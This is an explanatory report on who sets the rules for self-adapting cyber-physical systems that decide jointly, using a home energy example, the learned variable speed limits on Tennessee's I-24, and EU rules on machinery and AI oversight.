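# Who sets the rules when self-adapting physical systems decide together

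## Systems that adapt and decide together, and the rules they follow

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a solar inverter, a traffic sign or a vehicle. The *cyber physical systems* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also counts people among the components. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Griffor, Greer and colleagues, lists energy infrastructure, building control, transportation and health care among the uses. Many of these systems now adjust their own behaviour while they run, and many act on equipment or surroundings that other systems also affect. The result is then a joint decision, meaning an outcome that several systems produce by acting on each other's signals or effects and that none of them settles alone. The speed limits that software sets along a Tennessee motorway are one example, and an ordinary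 house provides a simpler one.

### A house with a heat pump, a battery and a car charger

Suppose a house has solar panels, a heat pump, a home battery and a car charger, and its electricity price changes every hour. The battery can charge at noon, when power is cheap, and run the heat pump in the evening. The car has to be fully charged by morning. All of these devices share one grid connection with one main circuit breaker.

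Ruddick (2026), in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, tested most of this on real hardware at a site near Brussels. The test used four copies of a house's electrical circuit, each with solar panels, a battery, and electric heaters that imitated household demand and car charging sessions. It left out home heating, though the thesis's simulations include a heat pump. Four kinds of controller took turns in the houses. Every 15 minutes, each sent separate power settings to the battery and the charger to keep the electricity bill low.

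Nobody can design these devices one at a time. The charger could draw 7.4 kW and the battery in one of the houses about 3 kW, but that house's connection allowed only 9.2 kW. Each device at full power stays within its own limit, but on a dark evening the two together overload the house's connection. In the same house, one controller, a small decision tree, gave the car a high charging power only when the home battery was almost full, and charged the battery from the grid only when the price was close to the day's minimum. So the car's charging depended on the battery, and the battery's charging from the grid depended on a market price that reflects what everyone else is buying.

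Under rules from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023), a local grid operator may also temporarily cut a device's power draw to 4.2 kW when its network faces damage or overload. *New stipulation on Section 14(a) of the German Energy Industry Act*, from the German Energy Agency (dena), lists heat pumps, storage batteries and car chargers among the devices covered, which includes all three devices in the example.

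### The control cycle, step by step

The basic mechanism is the feedback loop, a cycle of measuring a result, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. If the target is 20 °C and the sensor reads 18.5 °C, the heat pump works harder and the 1.5-degree gap shrinks. *Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops* (Brun, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, 2009) gives the main reason for using feedback, which is that it reduces the effects of uncertainty. A designer can't know when a resident will switch on the oven, but a loop that keeps measuring the load can respond when it happens.

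A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or settings while running, in response to what it measures. Engineers usually divide such a system into a managed system (here, the battery and the charger), which does the job users care about, and a managing system, which monitors and adjusts it. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, adds that the managing system takes its goals as an input, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) also describes the goals as ones that users define. The system therefore adapts how it meets its goals but does not set them.

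The managing system works through four steps, which the field calls monitor, analyse, plan and execute. One of the controllers in the Belgian test, which recalculated its schedule as conditions changed, makes a good illustration:

1. Monitor: it reads the charge level of the home battery and the car, the solar output, the household load and the hourly prices.
2. Analyse: it forecasts solar output and household load, and estimates from past charging sessions when the car will leave and how full it must be by then.
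3. Plan: it solves an optimisation problem to find the cheapest schedule for both devices that stays within the limits.
4. Execute: it sends the settings for the next 15 minutes, and then the cycle starts again.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, such as a model of how the battery charges. How well they work depends heavily on the quality of that knowledge. This controller did worse on real hardware than in simulation, which Ruddick attributes to real-time input data that were not reliable enough.

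### How several cycles connect

One cycle can run a house, but a street or a city's traffic needs several, and somebody has to choose how they connect. *On Patterns for Decentralized Control in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues, 2012) describes the arrangements in use and the drawbacks of each.

In a central arrangement, local units do the monitoring and executing, while a single unit analyses and plans for all of them. The example house works like this, with one energy manager for both devices. Having all the data in one place makes it easier to find the best plan for the whole. But the data have to travel, the centre becomes a bottleneck as the system grows, and it is a single point of failure. (In the Belgian test, a server restart interrupted the control program and cost two days of results.)

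In a layered arrangement, cycles in the lower layers act fast on a small part of the system, and cycles in the upper layers act slowly on a larger part. The Belgian houses had something close to this: a safety program checked the power limits every 5 seconds, or 180 times for each decision by the energy manager. The German network operator adds a layer above the house. Layering keeps each cycle simple, but Weyns and colleagues warn that goals on different layers can interfere with each other, and that a hierarchy with many layers may not guarantee that the whole system meets its specification.

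In a peer-to-peer arrangement, no part has authority over the others, either by design or because the parts belong to different owners who recognise no common authority. Peers can coordinate every step, including planning, but this takes time and many messages. Sharing only measurements and planning separately is faster and works better with large numbers of peers, but local decisions can conflict, in the worst case so persistently that the system never stops readjusting. In *STEMS* (2025), a study that uses energy data from buildings in Texas, the buildings share information about their state to coordinate their batteries and heating.

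Real installations mix these forms. A German house can have central control inside and also be subject to a layer of control run by the network operator. Its controller may exchange no messages with neighbouring houses.

### Messages, and effects without messages

Those neighbours still affect each other. The voltage at the far end of a power line drops when many houses on the line draw power and rises when their solar panels feed power in. A device that measures voltage and adjusts its output therefore responds to its neighbours, and its response changes the voltage that they measure. Some power-grid failures have spread this way.

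Weyns and Andersson (2013), in *On the Challenges of Self-Adaptation in Systems of Systems*, call the arrangement "local adaptations" and give an example from care work. Smart homes for elderly people switch services on and off by themselves, and care workers' devices also adapt on their own. A change in a few homes can then set off a series of changes in the workers' visiting schedules, even though the homes send each other nothing. Musil, Musil and colleagues, in *Patterns for Self-Adaptation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, trace such surprises to a basic feature of these systems, that each is part of the environment it measures and controls.

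A shared price can have the same effect as a shared wire. The decision tree that charges the home battery when electricity is near its cheapest is sensible for one house. But if every house on the street used it, all the batteries would start charging in the same hour, creating a new peak in demand that nobody had planned for.

When systems interact by sending messages, engineers can log the messages, read them and redesign their format. When systems interact through a shared voltage, a reading shows the combined effect of their actions but not which system did what.

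### Four degrees of adaptation

*On the Social Implications of Collective Adaptive Systems* (Bucchiarone, Cabri and colleagues, 2020) reserves "adaptive" for systems that can change their control rules, which would exclude a thermostat. Other authors use the word more loosely, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of adaptation by what changes.

The mildest form of adaptation is a change of output. The simplest controller in the Belgian test varied the battery's power all day by following one fixed rule, which was to charge from surplus solar power and discharge to meet the household's demand.

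The next kind of adaptation is a change of setting. Belgian bills include a charge for the month's highest quarter-hour of demand, so the optimising controller stored the highest peak so far, starting from 2.5 kW. After a 4 kW peak, for example, it no longer penalised plans for drawing up to 4 kW. The formula stayed the same, but the new number in it changed the controller's behaviour. Brun and colleagues describe a more general version, in which a second, slower loop monitors the main controller and adjusts its parameters.

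A system can also learn a new policy in operation, where a policy is the whole mapping from measurements to actions. One of the Belgian controllers used reinforcement learning, a method that tries out actions and favours those that earn a higher reward. It began by imitating the simple solar rule and then experimented. It had the highest bill of the four and took 992 kWh from the grid, against 595 kWh for the simple rule. This is weak evidence against learning in general, because the controller had only 12 days in each house, and an earlier simulation needed about 19 weeks to come within 5% of an optimising controller. The result does show that a system learning in operation makes mistakes on real equipment. The learned policy is also a neural network, which Ruddick calls a black box that could behave unexpectedly. A policy that does not learn can also perform badly when conditions change.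 The decision tree for one house, which its designers fitted to data from January to March, still charged the battery from midnight onwards in May, when waiting for the sun would have been cheaper.

The furthest-reaching degree of adaptation is a change to a rule that other systems share. In the Belgian test, the researchers made such a change themselves. The safety program had counted only active power, the part that does useful work. The test loads also drew reactive power, which does no work but still burdens a circuit breaker, and one house's main breaker blew. Halfway through the test, the researchers rewrote the limit in the safety program that all four controllers shared, which reduced the usable power from 9.2 kW to about 8.7 kW. Software could in principle make such changes, for instance if neighbouring controllers renegotiated which of them cuts back first. A bad shared rule affects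 everyone under it, including people whose own equipment works perfectly, while a bad setting raises only one household's bill.

### Five kinds of rule

Five kinds of rule govern what the house does.

| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Example from the house |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The quantity a system works to raise or lower, and the weights of its parts | The lowest bill, counting hourly energy prices, grid fees and the monthly peak charge |
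| Constraint | A limit that no action may break, whatever the objective | Total power stays below what the main breaker can carry |
| Coordination protocol | Which signals systems exchange, in what order they act and whose signal counts | The network operator sends one cap for the house, and the energy manager divides it among the devices |
| Override | When a person or a simpler program replaces a system's decision | The safety program lowers the charger's power if the breaker limit is at risk |
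| Amendment rule | Who may change the other rules, and how | The regulator may raise the guaranteed minimum power after a public consultation |

Objectives are only some of the rules that matter. In one of Ruddick's simulations, a controller had to heat a house cheaply while keeping it comfortable. The best decision tree held the temperature just above the bottom of the comfort range whenever people were at home. A cost objective pushes a system towards the nearest limit, so whoever chose the bottom of the range had more or less chosen the living room temperature. Objectives also leave things out. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, points out that adapting for one goal can harm other goals, and that small harms can add up until a system has drifted from its purpose.

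The kinds of rule also affect each other. The reinforcement learner lost one euro of reward each time the safety program corrected it, which made the override part of its objective. In Germany, the operator can override a device by cutting its consumption, but the guaranteed minimum of 4.2 kW constrains that override, so the operator may not switch the device off completely.

Protocols divide control between people as well as between machines. The Bundesnetzagentur lets households choose whether the operator controls each device directly or sets one cap that the household divides among its devices. A household that chooses the cap can use its own solar power on top of it, so its car may charge faster on a sunny afternoon while the cap is in force.

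Amendment rules are easy to overlook because the daily running of the house doesn't depend on them. The guaranteed minimum was 3.7 kW in the regulator's first proposal of November 2022. After responses to a consultation, the Bundesnetzagentur (2023) raised it to 4.2 kW, enough in most cases to charge a car in two hours for a 50-kilometre drive. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) includes amendment in its account of governance, which covers both how software agents should act and how the frameworks that govern them should evolve.

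### Where people stand

Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes two roles for a human operator. A human in the loop carries out part of the control cycle, for example by approving a plan before the software executes it. *EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that manage household energy, simulates users who give such approvals and checks the simulation against 584 responses from real people. A human on the loop watches the system run and acts only when necessary. In the Belgian test, one battery stopped responding and stayed that way until somebody intervened by hand.

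A human in command has a different kind of authority. This person or body decides whether to use the system, for what purpose and under which rules, and when to stop using it. They don't have to operate the controls themselves. Someone who approves every action may still not be in command if somebody else chose the options.

No resident can approve a safety correction every 5 seconds, so that work is left to the fast inner loop, in which machines control equipment. People mostly work in the slower outer loop, in which they judge the results and change the machines' rules. In Germany, the outer loop took about a year to get from the first proposal to final rules. It also has its own measuring step, because operators must publish when and how they cut consumption.

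### Questions that a single machine does not raise

Most questions of responsibility are easy to answer for a home battery that operates alone. The manufacturer wrote the rule, the owner can see what the battery does, and the owner knows whom to call if it fails. The answers become less clear when the battery is on a street with fifty others, all responding to the same price.

Perhaps nobody wrote a rule for the whole system. Fifty sensible rules produced the evening's peak, and none of them covers the street as a whole. The network operator can measure the load on the line but need not know the schedules inside the houses, while each household knows its own schedule but need not know the load on the line. Weyns and Andersson treat this as the normal condition of such systems, in which no single entity has both the knowledge and the authority to supervise the parts. Bucchiarone and colleagues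 find it unclear, both ethically and legally, who is responsible when something goes wrong. In the German case, the regulator can change the guaranteed minimum and a household can choose how its devices receive the cap, but neither power extends to the software that makes all the batteries charge at once.

People give four main answers to these questions. Some want public authorities to write common rules for the equipment and check that it complies. Others want society to set the goals, let the machines work out how to meet them, and revise the goals as results come in. A third group wants the people who live with the outcomes to make and amend the rules themselves. The most cautious want firm limits on what machines may decide jointly, and want people to keep making some decisions however well the machines perform.

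## A working example: learned speed limits on a Tennessee motorway

Interstate 24 (I-24) carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Nashville and Murfreesboro, and traffic repeatedly stops and starts in the morning rush. A driver doing 70 mph can come upon the back of a queue with little warning. Variable speed limits are a partial remedy. Electronic signs over the road lower the limit in steps, so drivers slow down before they reach the queue.

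Along 17 miles of the motorway, 67 of these signs hang about half a mile apart, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound. The Tennessee Department of Transportation switched them on in June 2023. Since 8 March 2024, a policy that researchers at Vanderbilt University trained in simulation has set each sign's limit every 30 seconds. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first system of its kind on a real road. Each controller chooses one limit, partly in response to its neighbour, so the controllers jointly decide the sequence of limits that a driver passes.

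### Training eight controllers to run 67 signs

The researchers used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several controllers learn in the same environment and each one's actions change the conditions the others face. They trained eight controllers upstream of a busy on-ramp on a simulated seven-mile stretch of I-24. For an hour, traffic entered at 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour, enough to create a queue, and then the flow halved so the queue could clear. The researchers assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, though a driver who obeys also holds back the cars behind.

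All eight controllers shared a single policy, so the researchers could copy it to 34 signs in a larger simulation and then to 67 on the real road without retraining it. They started in simulation because supply and construction problems delayed the data they had planned to use, from new roadside equipment, until June 2023 (Castro and Barbour, 2025, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, found that the measurements controllers received in simulation differed more from those on the road than one real day's measurements differed from another's.

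### Five inputs, five speeds and a three-part reward

Each controller receives five numbers. Two are the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the sensor) near its own sign, and two are the same measurements for the next sign upstream. The fifth is the limit that the next sign downstream is about to post. The controller has no information about traffic further away. It picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

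During training, each controller earned a reward at every step:

reward = *w*ₐ × adaptability + *w*ₛ × safety + *w*ₘ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term favours limits that step down smoothly towards the back of a queue. This encourages coordination, because a smooth descent also depends on the neighbours' limits. The mobility term favours high limits when traffic allows them. The researchers who developed the policy chose the three weights, *w*ₐ, *w*ₛ and *w*ₘ, which determine how much each term counts (*MARVEL*, 2023). Each controller learned to maximise its own total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less.

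The reward is used only in training. On the road, the software runs the finished policy, so an operator who wanted a little more mobility and a little less caution would have no setting to adjust. Someone would have to change the reward weights, train a new policy and release it.

### One round of decisions

The controllers decide in order, starting with the one furthest downstream, and each passes its limit to the next one upstream. This example has six signs, labelled A to F in the order a driver passes them. There is a queue at F, the last sign on the road, and a smaller queue at D. The traffic speeds and the policy's choices are invented, but the rules that act on them are the real ones. All figures are in mph, and the rows are in the order the controllers decide.

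| Sign | Traffic speed | Limit received from downstream | Permitted choices | Policy's choice | After speed matching | Posted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | 22 | 70 (default) | 30 to 70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| E | 43 | 30 | 30, 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| D | 24 | 40 | 30 to 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 46 | 30 | 30, 40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 58 | 40 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A | 66 | 50 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

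A sign may show at most 10 mph more than the next sign downstream. The software enforces this by removing the higher options before the policy chooses, so B can't post 60 even though its traffic is moving at 58.

At C, the policy chose 30 while traffic was moving at 46. A check called speed matching applies only when the policy picks 30, or picks 70 in dense traffic. It rounds the traffic speed up to the next multiple of ten, which is 50 here, and compares that with the downstream limit plus 10, which is 40. It uses the lower figure, so C's limit becomes 40, and B receives 40 as its input.

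Once every sign has a limit, the software goes along the row twice more. On the first pass, it lowers any limit above the legal maximum for its stretch, which is 55 at A. On the second, it looks for a bounce, meaning a single sign with a higher limit than the signs on either side. E is a bounce because a driver would see 30, then 40, then 30 again within about a mile, so the software lowers E to 30. (Where the two neighbours differ, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper uses the lower limit, and their 2025 paper uses the higher.) The traffic management centre's own software then checks the limits again and posts them. The driver passes 55, 50, 40, 30, 30 and 30.

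### Who wrote each rule

All five kinds of rule are present on I-24, and they come from different places.

| Kind of rule | On I-24 | Who set it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | The three-part reward and its weights | Vanderbilt researchers |
| Constraint | Limits fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next | A federal manual on traffic signs and signals |
| Constraint | Limits stay close to actual traffic speed | The traffic management centre |
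| Constraint | No single-sign bounces | Local operators |
| Constraint | A maximum limit for each stretch | The state transportation department; operators can set a different one during roadworks |
| Coordination protocol | Downstream signs decide first and pass on their limits | Vanderbilt researchers |
| Override | Checks replace choices that break a constraint | Vanderbilt researchers, to meet the requirements above |
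| Amendment rule | New software passes tests at the university and the department before it goes live | The researchers and the department |

The traffic management centre wanted speed matching because it could easily explain the limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues accept that this requirement rules out more exotic ways of breaking up stop-and-go waves. When the signs went live, a department official explained in NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes* that if traffic ahead is doing 55, drivers shouldn't be trying to enter that area at 70.

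It is hard to say how much smoothing the operators gave up. In *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable*, Raghavan, Ramirez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used 2022 data to model traffic on a 5.6 km stretch of the same road, and calculated that ideal speed limits could have removed 65% of the delay on one morning. A strict cap on the difference between neighbouring limits reduced this by 27 percentage points. The best plans slowed traffic well upstream of the bottleneck, which a driver on a clear road would find hard to understand.

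I-24's cap of 10 mph per half mile, or about 8 km/h per 400 metres, is much looser than the strict one, though. The model's caps ranged from 10 km/h down to 1.5. Updating limits only every 30 seconds also sacrifices little of the benefit, since limits in the model still removed 61% of the delay when they stayed fixed for a minute. Raghavan and colleagues did not test speed matching, and their model assumes that drivers follow the limits, so how much benefit is lost by making limits explainable on the real road is still unknown.

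### What "up to 98%" counts

From March to September 2024, the system made about 34 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. By the end of its first year it had made 70 million, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*, a notice on a website for researchers in the field. Zhang and colleagues report that the learned policy controlled the signs "up to 98% of the time" and that the checks overrode it the rest of the time.

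That figure leaves out ten signs, six westbound and four eastbound, whose maximum limit is 65 or 55 mph. The shared policy treats every sign as if it could show 70 mph, so whenever traffic is light it picks 70 for these ten signs too, and the software lowers it. With all signs included, the policy's choice remained unchanged 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound. The difference is little evidence of how well the policy chooses limits, because these corrections are routine and harmless. They happen because every sign uses the same policy.

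The rush-hour figures are more informative, because for much of the day the right limit is 70 mph and those easy decisions raise the average. Even without the ten signs, the policy's share fell to 93% in the westbound morning peak and 87% in the eastbound afternoon peak, mostly because of speed matching. The share also excludes the effect of the 10 mph rule, because the software removes forbidden options before the policy chooses and so never records a correction. A high percentage therefore shows only that the policy rarely broke the remaining rules. The researchers used other tests to judge whether its limits were good.

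### Earlier and more reliable warnings

For one test, the researchers used data from 276 cameras along a four-mile section to reconstruct journeys on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a simulated vehicle on one of these journeys dropped below 30 mph between two signs, they checked whether the sign before the slowdown had shown 30. The learned policy had given this warning in 88.6% of cases. An older program with hand-written rules, which ran in the background on the same radar data, would have done so in 74.4%. False warnings were equally rare for both, at under 2%.

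This is good evidence that the learned policy warns drivers more reliably, but only the learned policy was controlling the road, so the older program was responding to traffic that the learned policy had shaped. The score also depends on the data used to judge the policy. When the researchers used the same coarse radar data that the learned policy took as input, its score rose to 98%, so an operator without the cameras would have thought the system nearly perfect.

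The second test concerned sudden congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. Researchers marked 546 such events by hand in radar records from January to June 2024. The learned policy ran only as a test until 8 March. On average, it lowered a limit less than a minute after an event began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older program, a 75% improvement. Reports at the traffic management centre came more than nine minutes after the event began. Some staff there now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as an alarm and turn nearby cameras to look for a crash.

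### Fewer crashes, but how many fewer?

Zhang and colleagues also report that the system reduced the crash rate by 26% and halved the rate of secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption caused by an earlier crash. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. They classed a crash as "active" if the nearest sign was showing a reduced limit at the time. For the year before, when there were no signs, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to see when a sign would have shown a reduced limit.

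| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% fall is not in any row and seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise, on the assumption that crashes under active signs would otherwise have risen as well. Total crashes hardly changed, from 42.0 a month before to 42.3 after, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The latest official summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), reports the 14% fall.

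These figures can't be attributed to the learned policy alone. It ran for only about 15 weeks of the "after" year, and the older rules were used before that. Lane-control signs, which show a red X over a closed lane, were also introduced on the same day as the variable limits. The best way to address this would have been to switch the system off at intervals and compare the results. Castro and Barbour explain that the department didn't do this because it didn't want to deprive the public of the possible benefits.

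They instead compare each phase with the same months of 2021 and 2022. Crashes fell by 18% in the first three months, which the department counts as before its decision software went live. They then fell by 1% under the hand-written rules and by 16% under the learned policy. The last two figures favour the learned policy, but the 18% fall shows that a drop of that size could happen without it. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase, although with numbers this small the rise may be due to chance.

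*Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) gives the strongest estimate of the signs' overall effect. Gu and Han used other motorways around Nashville to predict what would have happened on I-24 without the signs. Rear-end crashes, the kind the signs should prevent, were 14% below the prediction, and suspected serious-injury crashes were 18% below it. A second federal summary, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), wrongly gives the 18% figure for suspected serious-injury crashes as the fall in all crashes. Secondary crashes fell 18%, from 213 in the two years before to 174 in the two years after. Gu and Han did not separate the effect of the learned policy from that of the older rules.

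All of these studies also depend on incomplete records. Over about five months, the traffic management centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that cameras detected on the four-mile section. Castro and Barbour add that the centre now misses fewer events because staff notice the signs changing. Better recording would raise the crash count for the "after" period, so the real benefit may be somewhat larger than the measured one.

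### Longer queues, and two ways to add up the benefits

The reward included mobility, but journeys did not get faster. Gu and Han found that peak-hour congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier after the signs went live and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to cautious settings. Westbound, the typical peak-hour delay rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile. Traffic was also growing, and journey times had been rising by about three minutes a year before the signs. In the second year, the average westbound peak journey fell by about a minute to 31.4 minutes. The signs may well have lengthened journeys, but the data can't separate their effect from that of traffic growth.

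Two official evaluations put very different values on the whole project, including the signs and roadside equipment. Castro and Barbour calculate benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, and Gu and Han $1.13. The results differ partly because Castro and Barbour cover 15 years with a low discount rate, while Gu and Han cover ten years with a high one. Castro and Barbour also count one fatal crash prevented per year, worth $13.2 million, or 44% of their yearly savings from crashes. Gu and Han left deaths out because there were too few to support a conclusion. This more cautious choice seems right, since fatal crashes only fell from about nine a year to eight.

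### Who changes the system, and who doesn't

The researchers describe training the I-24 system's policy in simulation, then extracting and installing it. None of the steps that run on the road updates the policy, so their account doesn't support Castro and Barbour's statement that the system "is now learning from real-world scenarios". The system has the mildest of the four degrees of adaptation, because its output changes every 30 seconds but its policy stays the same. It therefore can't show how controllers would behave if they kept learning from each other in live traffic.

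People change the system through software releases. The researchers run a new version on live data for about a month without letting it control any signs. The Tennessee Department of Transportation then connects it to the traffic centre's software and works through a checklist of expected behaviour. If the version passes, it goes live, and the university runs a copy to spot faults. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process. Some refined the learned policy's algorithm, and others added data sources or functions. According to the department's *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor* page, the project is in its second phase, with staff managing the motorway and preparing to connect the parallel main road.

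Drivers had no recorded part in choosing the weights or deciding how much delay to accept for a safer queue. For the department's evaluation, the project team invited five people to interviews, all staff or consultants at the traffic management centre. Drivers can still ignore the limits, and Gu and Han found that those in the fast lane often did, especially on the way into Nashville in the morning, while nearly everyone in the slow lane complied. The commuters who ignored them may think the limits are too low, or may just be late for work. Gu and Han recommend more enforcement and regular surveys that ask travellers about delay and safety.

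## The case for common rules set by public authorities

If the signs on I-24 work badly, drivers know whom to blame. The signs belong to a state department, the governor appoints its head, and Tennesseans elect the governor. Supporters of common public rules want every joint decision by machines to be the responsibility of someone the affected people can question, sue or vote out.

The case for common rules is strongest when a system affects people who never chose it. A household that buys a battery accepts the manufacturer's terms and can return the battery. Neighbours further along the power line never agreed to those terms, yet they can't avoid the battery's effect on their voltage. The contract between the manufacturer and the household won't protect them, because neither party has much reason to consider their interests.

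Manufacturers can't easily solve the problem on their own either. If the fifty home batteries on the street each draw 3 kW during the cheapest hour, they add 150 kW to the line. Spread evenly over three hours, they would add 50 kW. If one company made five of the fifty and programs only those five to spread out, the peak falls to about 140 kW. That company's customers then pay more than their neighbours because they buy some of their power in more expensive hours, while a competitor's customers benefit from the slightly lower peak without paying more. A rule that binds every manufacturer removes this disadvantage for companies that spread out charging.

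An authority can also collect information that no company has, because a legislature can give a regulator the right to demand records from every manufacturer whose systems operate on the street.

Public authorities can intervene before equipment goes on sale, when it connects to a network, while it is in use, and after it has caused harm.

### Connection codes and technical standards

A connection code lists the conditions that equipment must meet to join a shared network. For a power grid, it typically sets the voltage and frequency ranges in which a device must keep working. It also covers ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a short disturbance.

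The German cap on a household's devices is similar. A cap is unusually well suited to self-adapting equipment because the network operator can apply it without knowing anything about the software behind the meter, and the cap still holds if the household's controller learns a new policy.

European product laws usually state an aim, such as preventing errors in a machine's control logic from creating hazards, and leave the numbers and test procedures to standards organisations. If a manufacturer follows a technical standard that the EU has officially referenced, authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirement. This arrangement is efficient, but it weakens the argument from accountability because voters have no control over the committees that write the standards. It can also delay the law. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the EU's law on artificial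 intelligence, partly because the standards were late.

A limit meant for a single machine can determine how a whole group behaves. UN Regulation No. 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds to the vehicle in front at 60 km/h. The gap is meant to prevent collisions, but it also limits how much traffic a lane can carry. If every car were five metres long and kept exactly that gap at that speed, the lane could carry only about 1,900 cars an hour.

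### Approval before sale

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, directly addresses machines that change after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027, and an older directive covers machinery until then. Manufacturers must assess the risks, design the machine to reduce them and show that it meets a list of health and safety requirements. They can often check compliance themselves, but six riskier categories need an outside assessor. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, two of the six concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

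For machines of this kind, the regulation puts a fence around the learning:

- The risk assessment has to include hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the manufacturer can foresee them when the machine goes on sale.
- The control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
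- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Safety software must record data on its decisions, and those data must remain available for a year in case a national authority asks for them.

A machine may learn a new policy in operation as long as it doesn't change the safety limits the manufacturer set. A warehouse robot could learn to take a shorter route, for example, but not to move dangerously fast near people. This rule seems sensible, but the word "foresee" weakens it, because a manufacturer need not assess changes that nobody could have expected.

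The regulation also covers less than its subject suggests. To count as machinery, a product normally needs a drive system and at least one moving part, and other EU laws cover most motor vehicles and household appliances. The regulation is therefore very important in a factory but has little effect on the house with the battery and the car charger.

### Duties on operators

Some risks depend on how an organisation uses a system, so the law puts duties on users as well as manufacturers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system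 must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

In Europe, a learned policy like the one on I-24 would probably count as high-risk, since its purpose is to prevent crashes. Staff couldn't review every speed limit, so they would have to watch for odd patterns and have a reliable way to switch to a simpler method.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July 2026 amendment moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and set later dates for AI inside regulated products.

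| Rule | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026, for products that reach the market from that day |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
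| AI Act, older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The Machinery Regulation's requirements have their own row because the amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main route. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

The exemption for older systems is generous. A high-risk system already in use before the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. If a single unit is sold before that date, later units of the same model are exempt too. For a system that keeps learning, somebody will have to decide how much learned change counts as a change of design.

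The European Union's amendment also redefined "safety component" as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger people or property. Software that only optimises performance or adds convenience has no safety function. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, calls this a helpful clarification for businesses.

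It is hard to see how either half of the definition would cover joint decisions. Fifty batteries that overload a line by following the price have no safety purpose, and none of them has failed or malfunctioned, since each does what its manufacturer intended.

### Who may overrule whom

On the road, letting a machine overrule a person is sometimes safer than human oversight, which gives the person the final decision. Gharib, Lollini and colleagues (2020), in *Governance & Autonomy*, propose a way to specify which of the two applies. They study systems of systems, in which vehicles, roadside equipment and other cyber-physical systems can each operate independently but also serve a larger goal. They define governance as the rules, policies and decision criteria that guide the parts.

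Their example is overtaking on a two-lane road. Roadside units collect traffic information, and an assistance program in the car can warn the driver or take control. How much freedom the driver has depends on whether they can see the traffic unaided and whether they can overtake safely.

| Situation | Driver's autonomy | What the assistance program may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear view, safe to overtake | Full | Nothing |
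| Fog or a sharp bend, but safe with roadside information | Partial | Monitor and warn |
| Unsafe, whatever the driver can see | Limited | Monitor, warn and take control |

If a driver tries to pull out when the gap is too small, the program first gives a warning. If the driver carries on, the car won't change lanes. If the danger appears when the two vehicles are side by side, the program can abort the overtake and bring the car back behind the other vehicle.

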